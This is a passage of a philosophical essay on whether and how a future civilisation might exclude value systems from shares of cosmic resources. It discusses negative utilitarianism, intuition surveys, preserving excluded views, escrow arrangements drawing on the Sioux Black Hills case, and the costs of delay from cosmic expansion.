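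This view gives up separability. The thousandth vole's pain would add almost nothing because 999 other voles are already in pain, which is a strange belief for someone who cares especially about suffering. Mogensen quotes Derek Parfit's remark that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children", but on this view, how much a vole's pain matters now might depend on how many voles suffered in ancient Egypt.

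If the defender gives up completeness instead, she can say that at some step neither group's suffering is worse than the other's. This lets her avoid concluding that enough pleasant afternoons make up for the agony. But it doesn't show that the agony outweighs the afternoons, because the two may not be comparable either.

She could also accept the whole argument but object that the number is too large to reach. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no civilisation could produce 10⁹⁹ pleasant afternoons, and in practice nothing could compensate for the agony. But this reply depends on the ratio needed at each step. If eleven beings at one grade were enough to outweigh ten at the grade above, the final number would be only about 12,500. The sequence argument can rule out a threshold in principle, but it doesn't establish how much happiness is enough.

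### Trades that everyone wants

Ord's main objection applies to all four kinds of negative utilitarianism. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on each person's own wellbeing. If happiness counts for only a tenth as much as suffering, the moral result is 1 − 5 = −4, so a negative utilitarian should stop them, even though the trade is good for all of them. Ord thinks a theory that overrides people's interests in this way can't be called compassionate towards them.

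The stricter theories have worse problems. A lexical negative utilitarian would reduce everyone in a utopia to a life of potatoes and muzak to prevent one person from pricking her thumb on a rose. An absolute negative utilitarian wouldn't care whether the utopia kept its happiness.

Ord also suggests that people who feel drawn to these theories may really want to help whoever is worst off. He asks whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or bring some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If you would choose the second, you care at least partly about the wretched person, not only about suffering as such.

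Simon Knutsson (2016), a philosopher sympathetic to suffering-focused views, replied that Ord's essay is a poor guide to negative utilitarianism. He complains that Ord makes strong claims without enough caveats and doesn't direct readers to the published work that disputes them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* adds that Ord misrepresents Popper's moral and political views.

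One can also reply to the objection itself by holding that happiness fails to outweigh the worst parts of even a fairly good life, and so accepting the result Ord finds absurd. Another reply is that classical utilitarians who care only about pleasure override people's wishes too, since they might have to force someone into a machine that gives her pleasant but illusory experiences. In a reply to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues more generally that classical utilitarianism faces counterexamples similar to those against negative utilitarianism, but worse. For example, negative utilitarians may have to approve of painlessly destroying the world, while classical utilitarians may have to approve of killing everyone to make room for happier beings.

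Ord's objection has much less force against someone who objects only to trades between beings. She can let each person accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness and still deny that the hawk's 10 makes up for the vole's 5. None of Ord's four theories separates trades within one life from trades between beings, but the separateness of persons suggests this distinction.

### How much happiness do people require?

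Philosophers on both sides appeal to intuitions. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports online studies of Americans' intuitions. In one experiment, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. Some read that each inhabitant was either extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. They stated what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

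The other participants read that every inhabitant was happy for part of the time and unhappy for the rest. They required happiness about 75% of the time, almost the same figure. If the separateness of persons had influenced participants' answers, we would expect them to demand more happiness when it went to someone other than the person suffering.

The participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. To rule this out, the researchers told another 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and equal in intensity, and that the inhabitants would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average requirement fell to about 62% for populations and 60% for single lives, or about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants gave either 50% or 51%. So a large minority answered as classical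 utilitarians would, while the average was closer to weak negative utilitarianism. Because the average requirement was below 100%, it doesn't support the claim that people typically hold an absolute theory.

A third experiment, with 356 people, used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable, with mild unhappiness and happiness at −1 and +1. The last column of the table gives the percentage at which happiness and suffering would exactly cancel if we took the scale literally and added:

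| The world's two groups | Average percentage of happy people required | Percentage at which the total is zero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extremely happy, extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy, extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy, mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy, mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

In the second row, the average participant was more tolerant of suffering than a classical utilitarian. A world with 82% of its people at +1 and 18% at −100 has an average of about −17, yet participants thought it could be worth having. In the third row, they asked for 62% where 1% would be enough for a classical utilitarian. They seem to have responded much more to the proportions than to the intensities, so their answers are not reliable as precise exchange rates between happiness and suffering.

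Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. Participants thought adding an extremely happy person was about as good as adding an extremely unhappy one was bad, rating them 5.06 and 3.08 on a scale where 4 meant no change. The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman got much more negative answers in a pilot study of only 14 people, who were asked whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and 13 said that no number of people would be enough. They may have answered differently because they had to imagine causing the pain themselves, which is also what the civilisation would do if it let the community seed its planets.

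### The cost of making pain and pleasure

Even if people agreed on how to weigh suffering against happiness, they would still need to know how much of each a share could produce. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) considers computers that run conscious minds. He calls the hardware *hedonium* if it is optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and *dolorium* if it is optimised to produce the most pain. He expects the two to be equally efficient unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

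Our worst pains appear to be stronger than our best pleasures, which Shulman explains by evolution. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single mating adds only a few, so natural selection made the injury more painful than the mating is pleasurable. The designers of hedonium wouldn't have to copy that imbalance.

A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so good states of mind may also be rarer and harder to maintain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to bodily damage and pleasure to health, and that artificial minds need not have the same links.

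Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as a unit of each. He also points out that dolorium could be cheaper or easier to build even if it were no more energy-efficient once running. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* draws on the Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is right, there may be no pleasure as intense as the worst suffering, however advanced the engineering.

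Some philosophers are more confident that a common scale exists. Ole Martin Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. In a short video reply to Ord, Benthamite proposes using resources to define the units. One unit of happiness is what the happiest possible brain made from a given number of particles would feel, and one unit of suffering is the worst that a brain made from the same number could feel. This gives meaning to the claim that suffering counts twice as much as happiness, but it makes Shulman's equality true by definition, without showing whether the two brains' experiences would be equally intense.

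The answer affects how large a share could safely go to someone who wanted to cause suffering. Let *R* be the moral badness such a person could produce with a given amount of resources, divided by the goodness that everyone else could produce with the same amount. If everyone uses their resources as efficiently as possible, the harm cancels all the good when the harmful share is 1/(1 + *R*):

| *R* | Source of the figure | Harmful share that cancels the good |
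|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Equal costs and equal moral weight | 50% |
| 1.5 | Equal costs; average weight in the equal-intensity experiment | 40% |
| 3 | Equal costs; average weight in the torture experiment | 25% |
| 100 | Yudkowsky's supposition | About 1% |

If Shulman is right about the resources needed to produce happiness and suffering, and the two weigh equally, even a large minority bent on cruelty could not make the whole future bad with its own share of resources alone. But for someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain threshold, one being suffering beyond it is enough to make the future bad, whatever resources happiness and suffering require.

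Value systems also affect what others do with their shares. Another commenter on Shulman's essay observed that groups who want as much pleasure as possible are natural targets for extortion, because a rival can threaten to create pain unless they hand over resources. A future with a great deal of hedonium might therefore also contain more dolorium.

The wilderness community wouldn't build either. Shulman thinks that ordinary animal life, even on newly settled planets, would add a negligible amount to the total compared with either kind of hardware. If he is right, the community's starving deer would barely change a classical utilitarian's total in a galaxy full of hedonium. She would object mainly that the community's star systems could have held more hedonium. Someone who thinks that nothing can compensate for one deer's starvation would object to it just as strongly no matter how much hedonium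 there was.

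## What has to be preserved for an excluded value system to return?

The calculations about waiting assumed that the wilderness community could still have its planets if the civilisation changed its mind. Premise 2 supports this only if someone has kept records of the community or resources for it, and even that may not be enough. If the last member died a century ago, the community's writings may have been perfectly preserved, but there may be nobody left who wants to plant a forest.

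A value system needs four things to return:

- *A record* of what its members wanted and why.
- *Adherents*, meaning people or other agents who can hold the view and act on it.
- *Resources* that the adherents can use.
- *A sponsor* with the duty to restart the value system and the power to do so.

Librarians preserve a record by storing copies in different places. The copies can still decay, or people can deliberately destroy them. Even a perfect copy is of little use if its authors left out what everyone around them already knew. A view keeps its adherents as long as parents and teachers pass it on, but they may stop if the view becomes illegal or embarrassing. A custodian can hold resources for the group, but may spend them or let someone else take them over. The sponsor might be a court or a permanent office, which a later government could abolish or fill with people who don't care about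 the job.

In the wilderness example, waiting was worth 8 if the civilisation was certain to admit the community on learning that the worlds would be good. Suppose instead that each of the four requirements has a 90% chance of surviving the wait, independently of the others. All four then survive with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so waiting is worth about 5.2. That is still more than the 2.2 from granting an irrevocable share at once, and waiting remains better as long as each chance is above about 72%.

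Because the chances multiply, it helps most to protect the requirement least likely to be met. Raising one chance from 50% to 60% makes revival a fifth more likely, while raising one from 90% to 100% makes it only a ninth more likely. But the failures are probably not independent, since people who burn a group's books often drive away its teachers too.

### Epicureans, Cathars and Hebrew speakers

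The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught around 300 BC that everything consists of atoms moving through empty space and that the soul dies with the body. Most of his writings are lost, and his school had died out by the end of antiquity. But the Roman poet Lucretius had set out Epicurus's physics in a long poem, *On the Nature of Things*. In 1417 the Italian scholar Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of the poem, probably in a German monastery, and had a scribe copy it. His discovery put the poem back into circulation. Two ninth-century manuscripts also survive, so someone else might have found it eventually.

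The monks who copied Lucretius's poem did not believe it. A record can therefore survive for centuries among people who reject what it teaches, as long as they have some other reason to keep it, such as its good Latin. Epicurean physics also needed very little besides the text, since anyone who could read the poem could take up atomism without land or a living teacher.

The Cathars were Christian dissenters in southern France and northern Italy. Their Catholic opponents accused them of believing that an evil power had made the material world. A crusade against them began in 1209, and inquisitors hunted down the survivors over the following century. A few of the Cathars' own texts still exist, but historians know the movement largely through its persecutors' polemics and interrogation records. Some historians doubt that there was a single Cathar church with a settled doctrine before the inquisitors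 went looking for one. Someone who tried to revive Catharism from these sources might partly revive what the inquisitors had imagined.

The Cathars also depended on an unbroken line of people. Only somebody who had received their central rite, the *consolamentum*, could give it to others. In 1321 the authorities burned Guillaume Bélibaste, the last known Cathar minister in Languedoc, and the line could not be restarted from books.

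Hebrew is the most encouraging of the three cases. Jews had largely stopped speaking it at home by about 200 AD, but they kept praying and studying in it, and writing poems, letters and legal opinions in it. When Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and others began to promote it as an everyday language in the 1880s, many people could already read it. The revivers therefore did not have to decipher it, though they did have to coin words for modern things and raise children as native speakers.

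This suggests that followers of an excluded value system should keep practising as much of it as they safely can. The wilderness community could tend forests of plants and microbes, train ecologists and teach its children why wildness matters, without creating any animals that might starve. The comparison with Hebrew is limited, because nobody thought that praying in Hebrew would cause suffering on a planetary scale, whereas some value systems may have no harmless part to practise.

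### Would it be the same view?

Pierre Gassendi, a French priest who revived Epicurean atomism in the seventeenth century, taught that God had created the atoms and that humans have an immortal soul. Epicurus would have rejected both claims. Gassendi recovered much of Epicurus's physics but discarded one of its main purposes, which was to free people from the fear of gods and of punishment after death.

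Readers of the wilderness community's books might similarly admire its forests but stock them with robot prey that feels nothing, as Tomasik's compromise would allow. The founders could reasonably say that this was a different value system. But a community that had never been excluded would also have changed over a thousand years, just as modern Hebrew differs from the Hebrew of the Bible. A fairer test is whether the founders, after learning what had happened since their time, would recognise the revived view as a development of their own, but nobody can carry out that test with texts alone.

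How much this matters depends on why the civilisation wants the value system back. If it has learned that wild worlds are a great good, it needs only people who will create them, whether or not they call themselves heirs of the community. If it thinks it wronged the community's members by denying them a share, giving one to strangers who have read their books would do little to right that wrong.

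### Storing values and minds

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) gives another example of what texts leave out. We can't work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create, because they didn't record enough of their views. The paper argues that much fuller records would be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

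Engineers might then be able to reproduce a person's brain in software, which is called *whole-brain emulation*. A later generation could ask an emulated community member about cases she had never considered. If emulation proves impossible, an AI could instead learn the community's values by discussing many kinds of difficult cases with its members while they were still alive.

Digital copies also need not degrade. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of error is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. Storing the copies far apart protects them from local disasters such as earthquakes. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all. For an unpopular value system, however, deliberate destruction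 may be the main danger, as it was for the Cathars.

A stored mind could also change its values as it learned about the world it woke up in. One proposal is to start a fresh copy for each important question and tell it only what it needs to know. Several copies could learn the background in different ways and then discuss their answers. The founders' copies could judge whether the revived view was still theirs, which would come close to the test that texts can't provide.

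The authors are confident in the claim about storage, but less sure that engineers could give an AI the intended values and keep those values stable. They argue about what is feasible and do not predict that anyone will do it. A civilisation could use the same methods to preserve its verdict against the community.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, propose storing AI systems for the systems' own sake. They think it is unclear whether current systems are conscious, but want developers to keep enough information about the most advanced ones to reconstruct them later. Ideally, a developer would save a system's complete state when shutting it down. Failing that, it would save the trained model, its training data and every input needed to recompute that state. They suggest that developers might reasonably spend about 0.1% of their budget on this,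 though they offer all their proposals tentatively.

Part of their reasoning resembles the case for excluding first. Developers may have to restrict an AI for public safety, and they may owe it something in return. If they keep a copy, people can compensate the AI once the danger has passed. Unlike a vole that died of cold, a stored mind would have a later life in which something could make up for its suffering.

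The same technology could help the community's human members, who might otherwise die before readmission. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. If they are right, a stored member could wake up after two centuries and plant her forest, although she would have lost everyone she knew who wasn't also stored.

### Which views are worth the expense?

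A civilisation that has excluded thousands of value systems may not want to pay to preserve all of them in such detail. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, considers a similar choice about species, landscapes and ways of life. He treats letting something disappear as an irreversible investment. The return is the money people save by not protecting it, but they lose whatever it is worth now or would have been worth later.

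Postponing it can have option value, as it did with the wild corn. Westeren describes an odd cliff that people today would pay very little to save from the sea. It might turn out to contain a useful mineral, or future people might find it beautiful. They might also discover that it was valuable all along and we had misjudged it, which is the possibility closest to a wrongful exclusion.

Since nobody knows which of these things will happen, Westeren recommends preserving things that differ from one another, especially *last specimens*, such as the only remaining steppe. By this reasoning, the wilderness community's records would be more valuable if no other group wanted worlds with real predators than if a dozen similar groups already had shares.

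One objection is that future people will get used to whatever is left. Westeren replies that under repressive regimes, many people go on valuing forbidden ways of life even when they suffer greatly for it. He then considers the rejoinder that those people can hope the regime will fall, whereas nobody can hope for the return of an extinct species. An excluded value system with a good archive is more like a forbidden way of life than an extinct species, so his reply may be stronger for it than for his own examples. Still, the Mormons' change of mind about polygamy suggests that people don't always keep valuing what is forbidden.

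Westeren thinks we have a strong reason not to preserve things that harm us now, even if keeping them has option value. This exception could remove most excluded value systems from the list. The civilisation excluded the wilderness community, for example, precisely because its worlds might be harmful. But the civilisation can preserve the means to restart a practice without preserving the practice itself. Frozen genomes can't suffer, so it can keep the community's plans without keeping any wolves alive. It has more reason to hesitate over Yudkowsky's people who want to build a hell, because a thief who woke their stored minds might help them build it.

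### Holding a share in escrow

When someone buys a house, a third party often holds the money until the seller hands over the title. This arrangement is called *escrow*. The civilisation could do something similar with the wilderness community's share:

1. *Set the resources aside.* The civilisation lists the star systems and the equipment needed to seed them, and bars everyone from settling or mining there.
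2. *Appoint a custodian.* This should be someone who gains nothing from either keeping the planets or releasing them.
3. *Write the release condition before the evidence arrives.* For example, the custodian might release the planets if a trial ecosystem has few famines and two of three panels judge most of its animals' lives worth living. The community would choose one panel.
4. *Set dates for review.* The agreement also states what happens if nobody carries out a review.
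5. *Release the share in stages.* If the original members have died, the custodian first uses the stored records to find and teach new adherents.
6. *Let the beneficiaries challenge the custodian.* They or their representative can inspect the accounts and sue in a court that the custodian does not control.

The fourth step is harder than it looks, because the civilisation must decide what happens if nobody holds the review. If the planets stay in escrow, it can exclude the community for ever by doing nothing. If they are released, it may include the community through neglect, which is the mistake it was trying to avoid. It could instead transfer them to a second custodian, who must hold the review within a fixed time. None of these rules recovers what the planets could have produced while idle, or guarantees that people will be willing to release them.

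An AI custodian might be harder to corrupt. Bostrom and Shulman discuss *treaty bots*, AI systems that enforce an agreement between parties who don't trust each other. The two sides could build one together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't detect. Or the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it. The wilderness community would probably be the less skilled side, so it would design its own custodian. This works only if the community can design a good enough custodian and the civilisation doesn't later overpower it.

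### The money the Sioux refused

The United States government has held money and land in trust for Native American tribes since the nineteenth century, and has often managed them badly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Management of Tribal Trust Funds* (2026), 300,000 people with individual accounts sued in 1996, claiming that the government had failed to collect and pay out revenue from their land. Congress settled the case fourteen years later. By then it had passed a law requiring the government to carry out basic duties such as accounting for balances, sending statements and employing enough staff. According to the Interior Department, which manages the money, the Obama administration also settled claims by more than 100 tribes for over $3.7 billion in total.

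Inheritance also complicates long-lasting trusts. The Congressional Research Service points out that as land passes to more heirs, some accounts become so small that they may cost more to run than they are worth. A custodian holding planets for hundreds of generations would do better to hold them for the community as a whole than for each member's descendants.

A custodian can fail even when the rules are clear, as the United States did with the Black Hills of South Dakota. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, it reserved the Hills for the Sioux and agreed that no later treaty could give up any of the reservation unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it. An Army expedition found gold there in 1874. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the Army at first kept prospectors out, but in 1875 President Grant secretly decided that it should stop resisting them. Congress then refused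 to fund any more food for the Sioux unless they gave up the Hills. Only 10% of the men signed the resulting agreement, but Congress enacted it in 1877.

The Sioux had reserved land, a guard and a strict condition for giving the land up. But the guard answered to a government that wanted the gold in the Black Hills, and the Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They lost in 1942 and tried again. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus interest.

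The U.S. Court of Claims' *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) awarded simple interest of 5% a year on the original sum. The award came to about $106 million in July 1980, according to *Sioux Nation refuses payout for stolen land* (Giago, 2022). With compound interest, it would have been roughly $2.7 billion. An escrow agreement should therefore specify what happens to the earnings as well as to the original resources.

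The Sioux have never taken the money, although many of them are very poor. PBS's *The Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011) reported unemployment above 80% on the Pine Ridge Reservation. The Interior Department has invested the award for them, but published estimates of its size differ. In 2022 Giago put the total at $863 million, including a smaller award for other land, which is well below the $1.3 billion PBS gave in 2011. Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts it at more than $2 billion.

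The uncertainty is partly deliberate. Nauman reports in *Black Hills still not for sale* that the Oglala Sioux, one of the tribes concerned, opposed a journalist's request for the balance. They feared that business partners would bargain harder and that individuals would press for immediate payments. A custodian may therefore need to give its accounts to the beneficiaries without publishing them. The agreement also has to specify who speaks for the beneficiaries when they disagree.

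Frank Star Comes Out, the Oglala Sioux president, told Nauman that his people would never give up their holy land for money. He also suspected that the request for the balance was meant to get the tribe to accept the award implicitly. So the Sioux have at least two reasons to refuse the money, because it can't replace these particular hills and because taking it might look like agreeing to the sale. The second reason would remain even if someone offered them identical hills elsewhere.

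Westeren helps to explain why a substitute may not be enough. If future people want an extinct tree only for its sap, a synthetic version may satisfy them. But people can also value a thing for its own sake, as we value someone we love, and then nothing else with the same useful or beautiful qualities will do. While the Sioux's money sits in trust, other people keep using the land. Inside Climate News' *America's Mining Future Echoes Its Colonial Past* reports that mining companies, which had already come to the Black Hills for gold and uranium, have now found lithium there.

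The wilderness community has never had a planet, so it might accept any barren one of the right size and temperature. Its custodian could then exchange one star system for another, but holding money instead would be risky, because there may be no suitable planets left to buy when the escrow ends. A group whose temple stands on a particular moon needs that moon. While a group still has living members, the civilisation should ask them which substitutes they would accept.

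## How much is lost while a value system waits for its share?

Even if a custodian guarded the wilderness community's planets perfectly for 10,000 years, it could still hand over less than the civilisation originally refused to give the community. During the wait, stars would burn with no life around them, and some distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach. The first of the two main replies to excluding first is that these losses are astronomical.

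### Lives lost every second

Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster alone, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. Very advanced engineers might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and he assumes that 10¹⁷ per second would be enough to simulate a human brain. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for every second.

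He gives a second figure that does not depend on simulated people. If an average star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives.

Both figures assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom thinks this assumption is undemanding, because anyone able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But people dispute whether it holds for the wilderness community, which could feed its animals but would choose not to.

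Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that it matters much more whether settlement ever happens than when it starts. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. An *existential risk* is a risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of potential. Bostrom calculates that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

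Similar reasoning applies to a wait that makes a wrongful inclusion less likely. But if the civilisation learns nothing and becomes no safer while it waits, the ten trillion lives per second are lost for no benefit.

*Forecast for the Next Eon* emphasizes speed instead, warning that if we approach space too conservatively, we could lose a substantial fraction of all the moments of experience we might have had. Whether the fraction is substantial depends on how long the delay lasts and how quickly the reachable universe shrinks.

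### Galaxies that move out of reach

The space between distant galaxies is stretching at an increasing rate. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the other 54 galaxies of its Local Group, but everything beyond the group is receding. If the space between a ship and a distant galaxy stretches fast enough, the ship will never reach it, just as an ant can't reach the end of a rubber band that is being stretched too fast.

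In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. He calls the region within that distance the *affectable universe*. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

The radius of this region, *R*, shrinks by about one light-year each year, measured in today's distances. The region's volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3/*R*. With *R* at 16.5 billion light-years, that is roughly one part in five billion. This puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach each year.

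A value system with a 1% share would have about 200 million galaxies. If it waited 10,000 years, it would lose two millionths of them, or about 400. At the low end of Ord's range, an average galaxy has 50 billion stars, so the loss comes to 20 trillion stars. The table applies his yearly rate to the first two delays and his own rounded figures to the others:

| Delay | Fraction lost | Galaxies lost from a 1% share |
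|---|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 2 billionths | 0.4 |
| 10,000 years | 2 millionths | 400 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 40,000 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 4 million |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 40 million |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 160 million |

These fractions are similar for ships at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. But the total number of galaxies the ships can reach depends heavily on their speed. Ships at half the speed of light can reach only half as far as light can, and so only an eighth of the volume. If waiting 10,000 years let the civilisation launch at 51% of the speed of light instead of 50%, it would reach about 6% more galaxies, a gain thousands of times larger than the loss from waiting. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore sees no need for a "grand strategy of haste".

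The 3/*R* estimate treats a galaxy as equally valuable no matter when the settlers arrive. But if they live on starlight, they also lose the light that the stars give off before they get there. Ord estimates the yearly loss in this case at 4/*R*, where *R* is now the distance the settlers could cover before the stars burn out. The 4 appears because the total light they collect grows with the fourth power of that distance, three powers for space and one for time. A wait of 10,000 years would lose about 2.4 millionths of that light if *R* is still 16.5 billion light years, or 40 millionths if it is only 1 billion.

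Alien civilisations could also increase the loss from waiting. Suppose civilisations arise *D* light-years apart on average, expand at a fraction *f* of the speed of light, and keep whatever they reach first. A civilisation that starts a year late then loses about 3*f*/*D* of what it would have had, because its neighbours reach that part first. If *D* is a billion and *f* is close to 1, a 10,000-year wait loses about 0.003%.

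Aliens might eventually settle the galaxies lost in this way. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives a guess of around 50% for the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out. A total utilitarian would have to subtract whatever good the aliens did in the lost galaxies from the loss caused by our delay.

The figures also depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the energy driving the expansion stays constant. Ord accepts that this is not settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no finite limit on how many galaxies a patient civilisation could reach, though it would still have to worry about neighbours. If the acceleration grew strong enough, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and the civilisation might have much less time to deliberate.

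### Fractions or totals?

A total utilitarian can measure the loss in stars or as a fraction of her share and get the same answer, as long as she measures the gain from waiting the same way. A 1% share contains about 10¹⁹ stars on the low estimate. If waiting improves what happens around those stars by 0.0003%, the improvement is worth as much as 30 trillion extra stars, which is more than the 20 trillion lost. The loss can look decisive or trivial if she mixes the two measures, for example by comparing 20 trillion stars with a gain of 0.0003%.

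Fractions are a convenient measure of the loss when waiting improves judgement, because better judgement improves the use of the whole share, but they are misleading when the benefit of waiting has a fixed size. If the civilisation delays for a year only because its officials find the subject tedious, a total utilitarian should object that sparing them the tedium isn't worth losing several galaxies, however small a fraction of the share those galaxies are.

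Other views need other measures:

- *A limited ambition.* If the wilderness community wants a thousand living worlds and sees little value in more, it loses almost nothing while a thousand suitable worlds remain.
- *A particular place.* If a group reveres one galaxy near the edge of the affectable universe, it loses everything on the day that galaxy becomes unreachable.
- *A threshold for suffering.* Someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering will accept the loss of any number of happy galaxies to make such suffering less likely. But if the excluded group would have prevented suffering in those galaxies, she should count every one.
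- *Neutrality about creating happy lives.* The people who never come to exist lose nothing, so the cost falls on those who are alive during the wait.

In the earlier example, waiting and learning the truth was better than granting an irrevocable share unless the civilisation lost more than about 72% of the planets while waiting. Cosmic expansion alone would take between one and ten billion years to put that many out of reach. A total utilitarian who expects to learn anything useful in 10,000 years therefore has little reason to worry about cosmic expansion, though her neighbours may be a much greater threat.

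### Three kinds of waiting

Ord's yearly fraction assumes that the galaxies are still available when the ships leave. This may or may not be true of the community's share, depending on what everyone else does in the meantime:

| During a wait of 10,000 years | What the community loses from its 200 million galaxies |
|---|---|
| Everyone stays at home | About 400 |
| Others expand but leave its share alone | About 400, or fewer if caretakers leave early |
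| Others expand and take its share | All 200 million |

The last loss is half a million times the first.

If everyone stays home, all value systems lose the same fraction, and nobody gains an advantage over the community. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests several ways to arrange this, such as making travel beyond the solar system, or claims to its resources, conditional on international agreement. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delay may require more cooperation than is feasible, because companies want the profits and governments fear that their adversaries will dominate space.

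*The nutshell kings* (2022) asks how long a delay would be "sufficient", and compares advocates of delay to people who keep postponing action on climate change. The comparison is weak on how much is lost, since a decade of inaction on the climate does far more than a few billionths of the possible damage. But the question is a good one, because if nobody says what the civilisation is waiting for, each generation can leave the work to the next.

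Others could keep expanding while the community's share was held in some form of escrow. They would have to respect the escrow even as they grew much richer than the community. The physical loss might be only 400 galaxies, but by the end of the wait the community could be a small claimant among far larger ones.

If nobody reserves a share, the outcome depends on the race to claim resources. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, imagines two groups of the same species who each want as much of the universe as possible. He assumes that neither can profitably capture what the other holds, because a defender could destroy the resources first. If both start together and can see each other's plans, the richer group gets everything, because it can match every probe its rival sends and use its extra resources to make its own probes a little faster.

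Nearby resources are useful mainly because they let a group send faster probes. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes that reach a place 200 light-years away in 240 years. A weaker group's probes would take 361 years, but if that group first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can get there in 214 years. A value system excluded from the nearby stars cannot do this, so it will probably lose the distant ones too.

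A late start is not always fatal. A probe that leaves *d* years later at the higher speed v₂ still arrives first at a distance L if

L/v₁ > *d* + L/v₂.

If both groups' ships travel close to the speed of light, an excluded group that starts 10,000 years late would need ships faster than its rivals' by a hundred-thousandth of light speed to catch up over a billion light-years. But its rivals would have had those 10,000 years to improve their own ships.

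Such races might begin within the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever builds a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun will control the future, since nothing on Earth could compete with that much power. Forethought has a similar worry, because the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The community could then lose its share before anyone had left for another star.

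Exclusion may make the race harder to prevent. Sandberg points out that the weaker side does badly if everyone waits until technology is mature and then launches openly, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret. A group that has just learned it will get nothing has an especially strong reason to do this. In earlier work, he and a colleague estimated that a small part of one solar system's resources would be enough to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, so even a small group that broke the rules could have a large effect. A reserve that the excluded group trusted would give it less reason to try.

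Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers a race for star systems in which the winners can defend what they claim indefinitely. Some winners might later trade or give systems away, but the final division would still depend heavily on the initial one. A readmitted community with nothing to trade could get star systems only as gifts.

### Claiming now and deciding later

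The civilisation could try to avoid these losses by sending caretaker machines to the galaxies at once and deciding later who may use those galaxies. The machines would hold each star system, build little and wait for instructions.

Light travels faster than the caretaker machines, so the civilisation can send them out first and decide later. At 90% of the speed of light, the caretakers can reach about 73% of the galaxies in the affectable universe. A message could leave Earth more than 1.6 billion years after them and still arrive at every galaxy they had reached. At 99% of the speed of light, they could reach 97% of the galaxies, and the civilisation would still have more than 160 million years to decide.

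Leaving the galaxies idle may also waste little of their energy. According to Ord, stars give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. A group that could harvest energy in this way would lose little if the starlight went unused. The wilderness community would lose more, since its forests need sunlight, but 10,000 years is a millionth of the roughly ten billion years that a star like the Sun shines.

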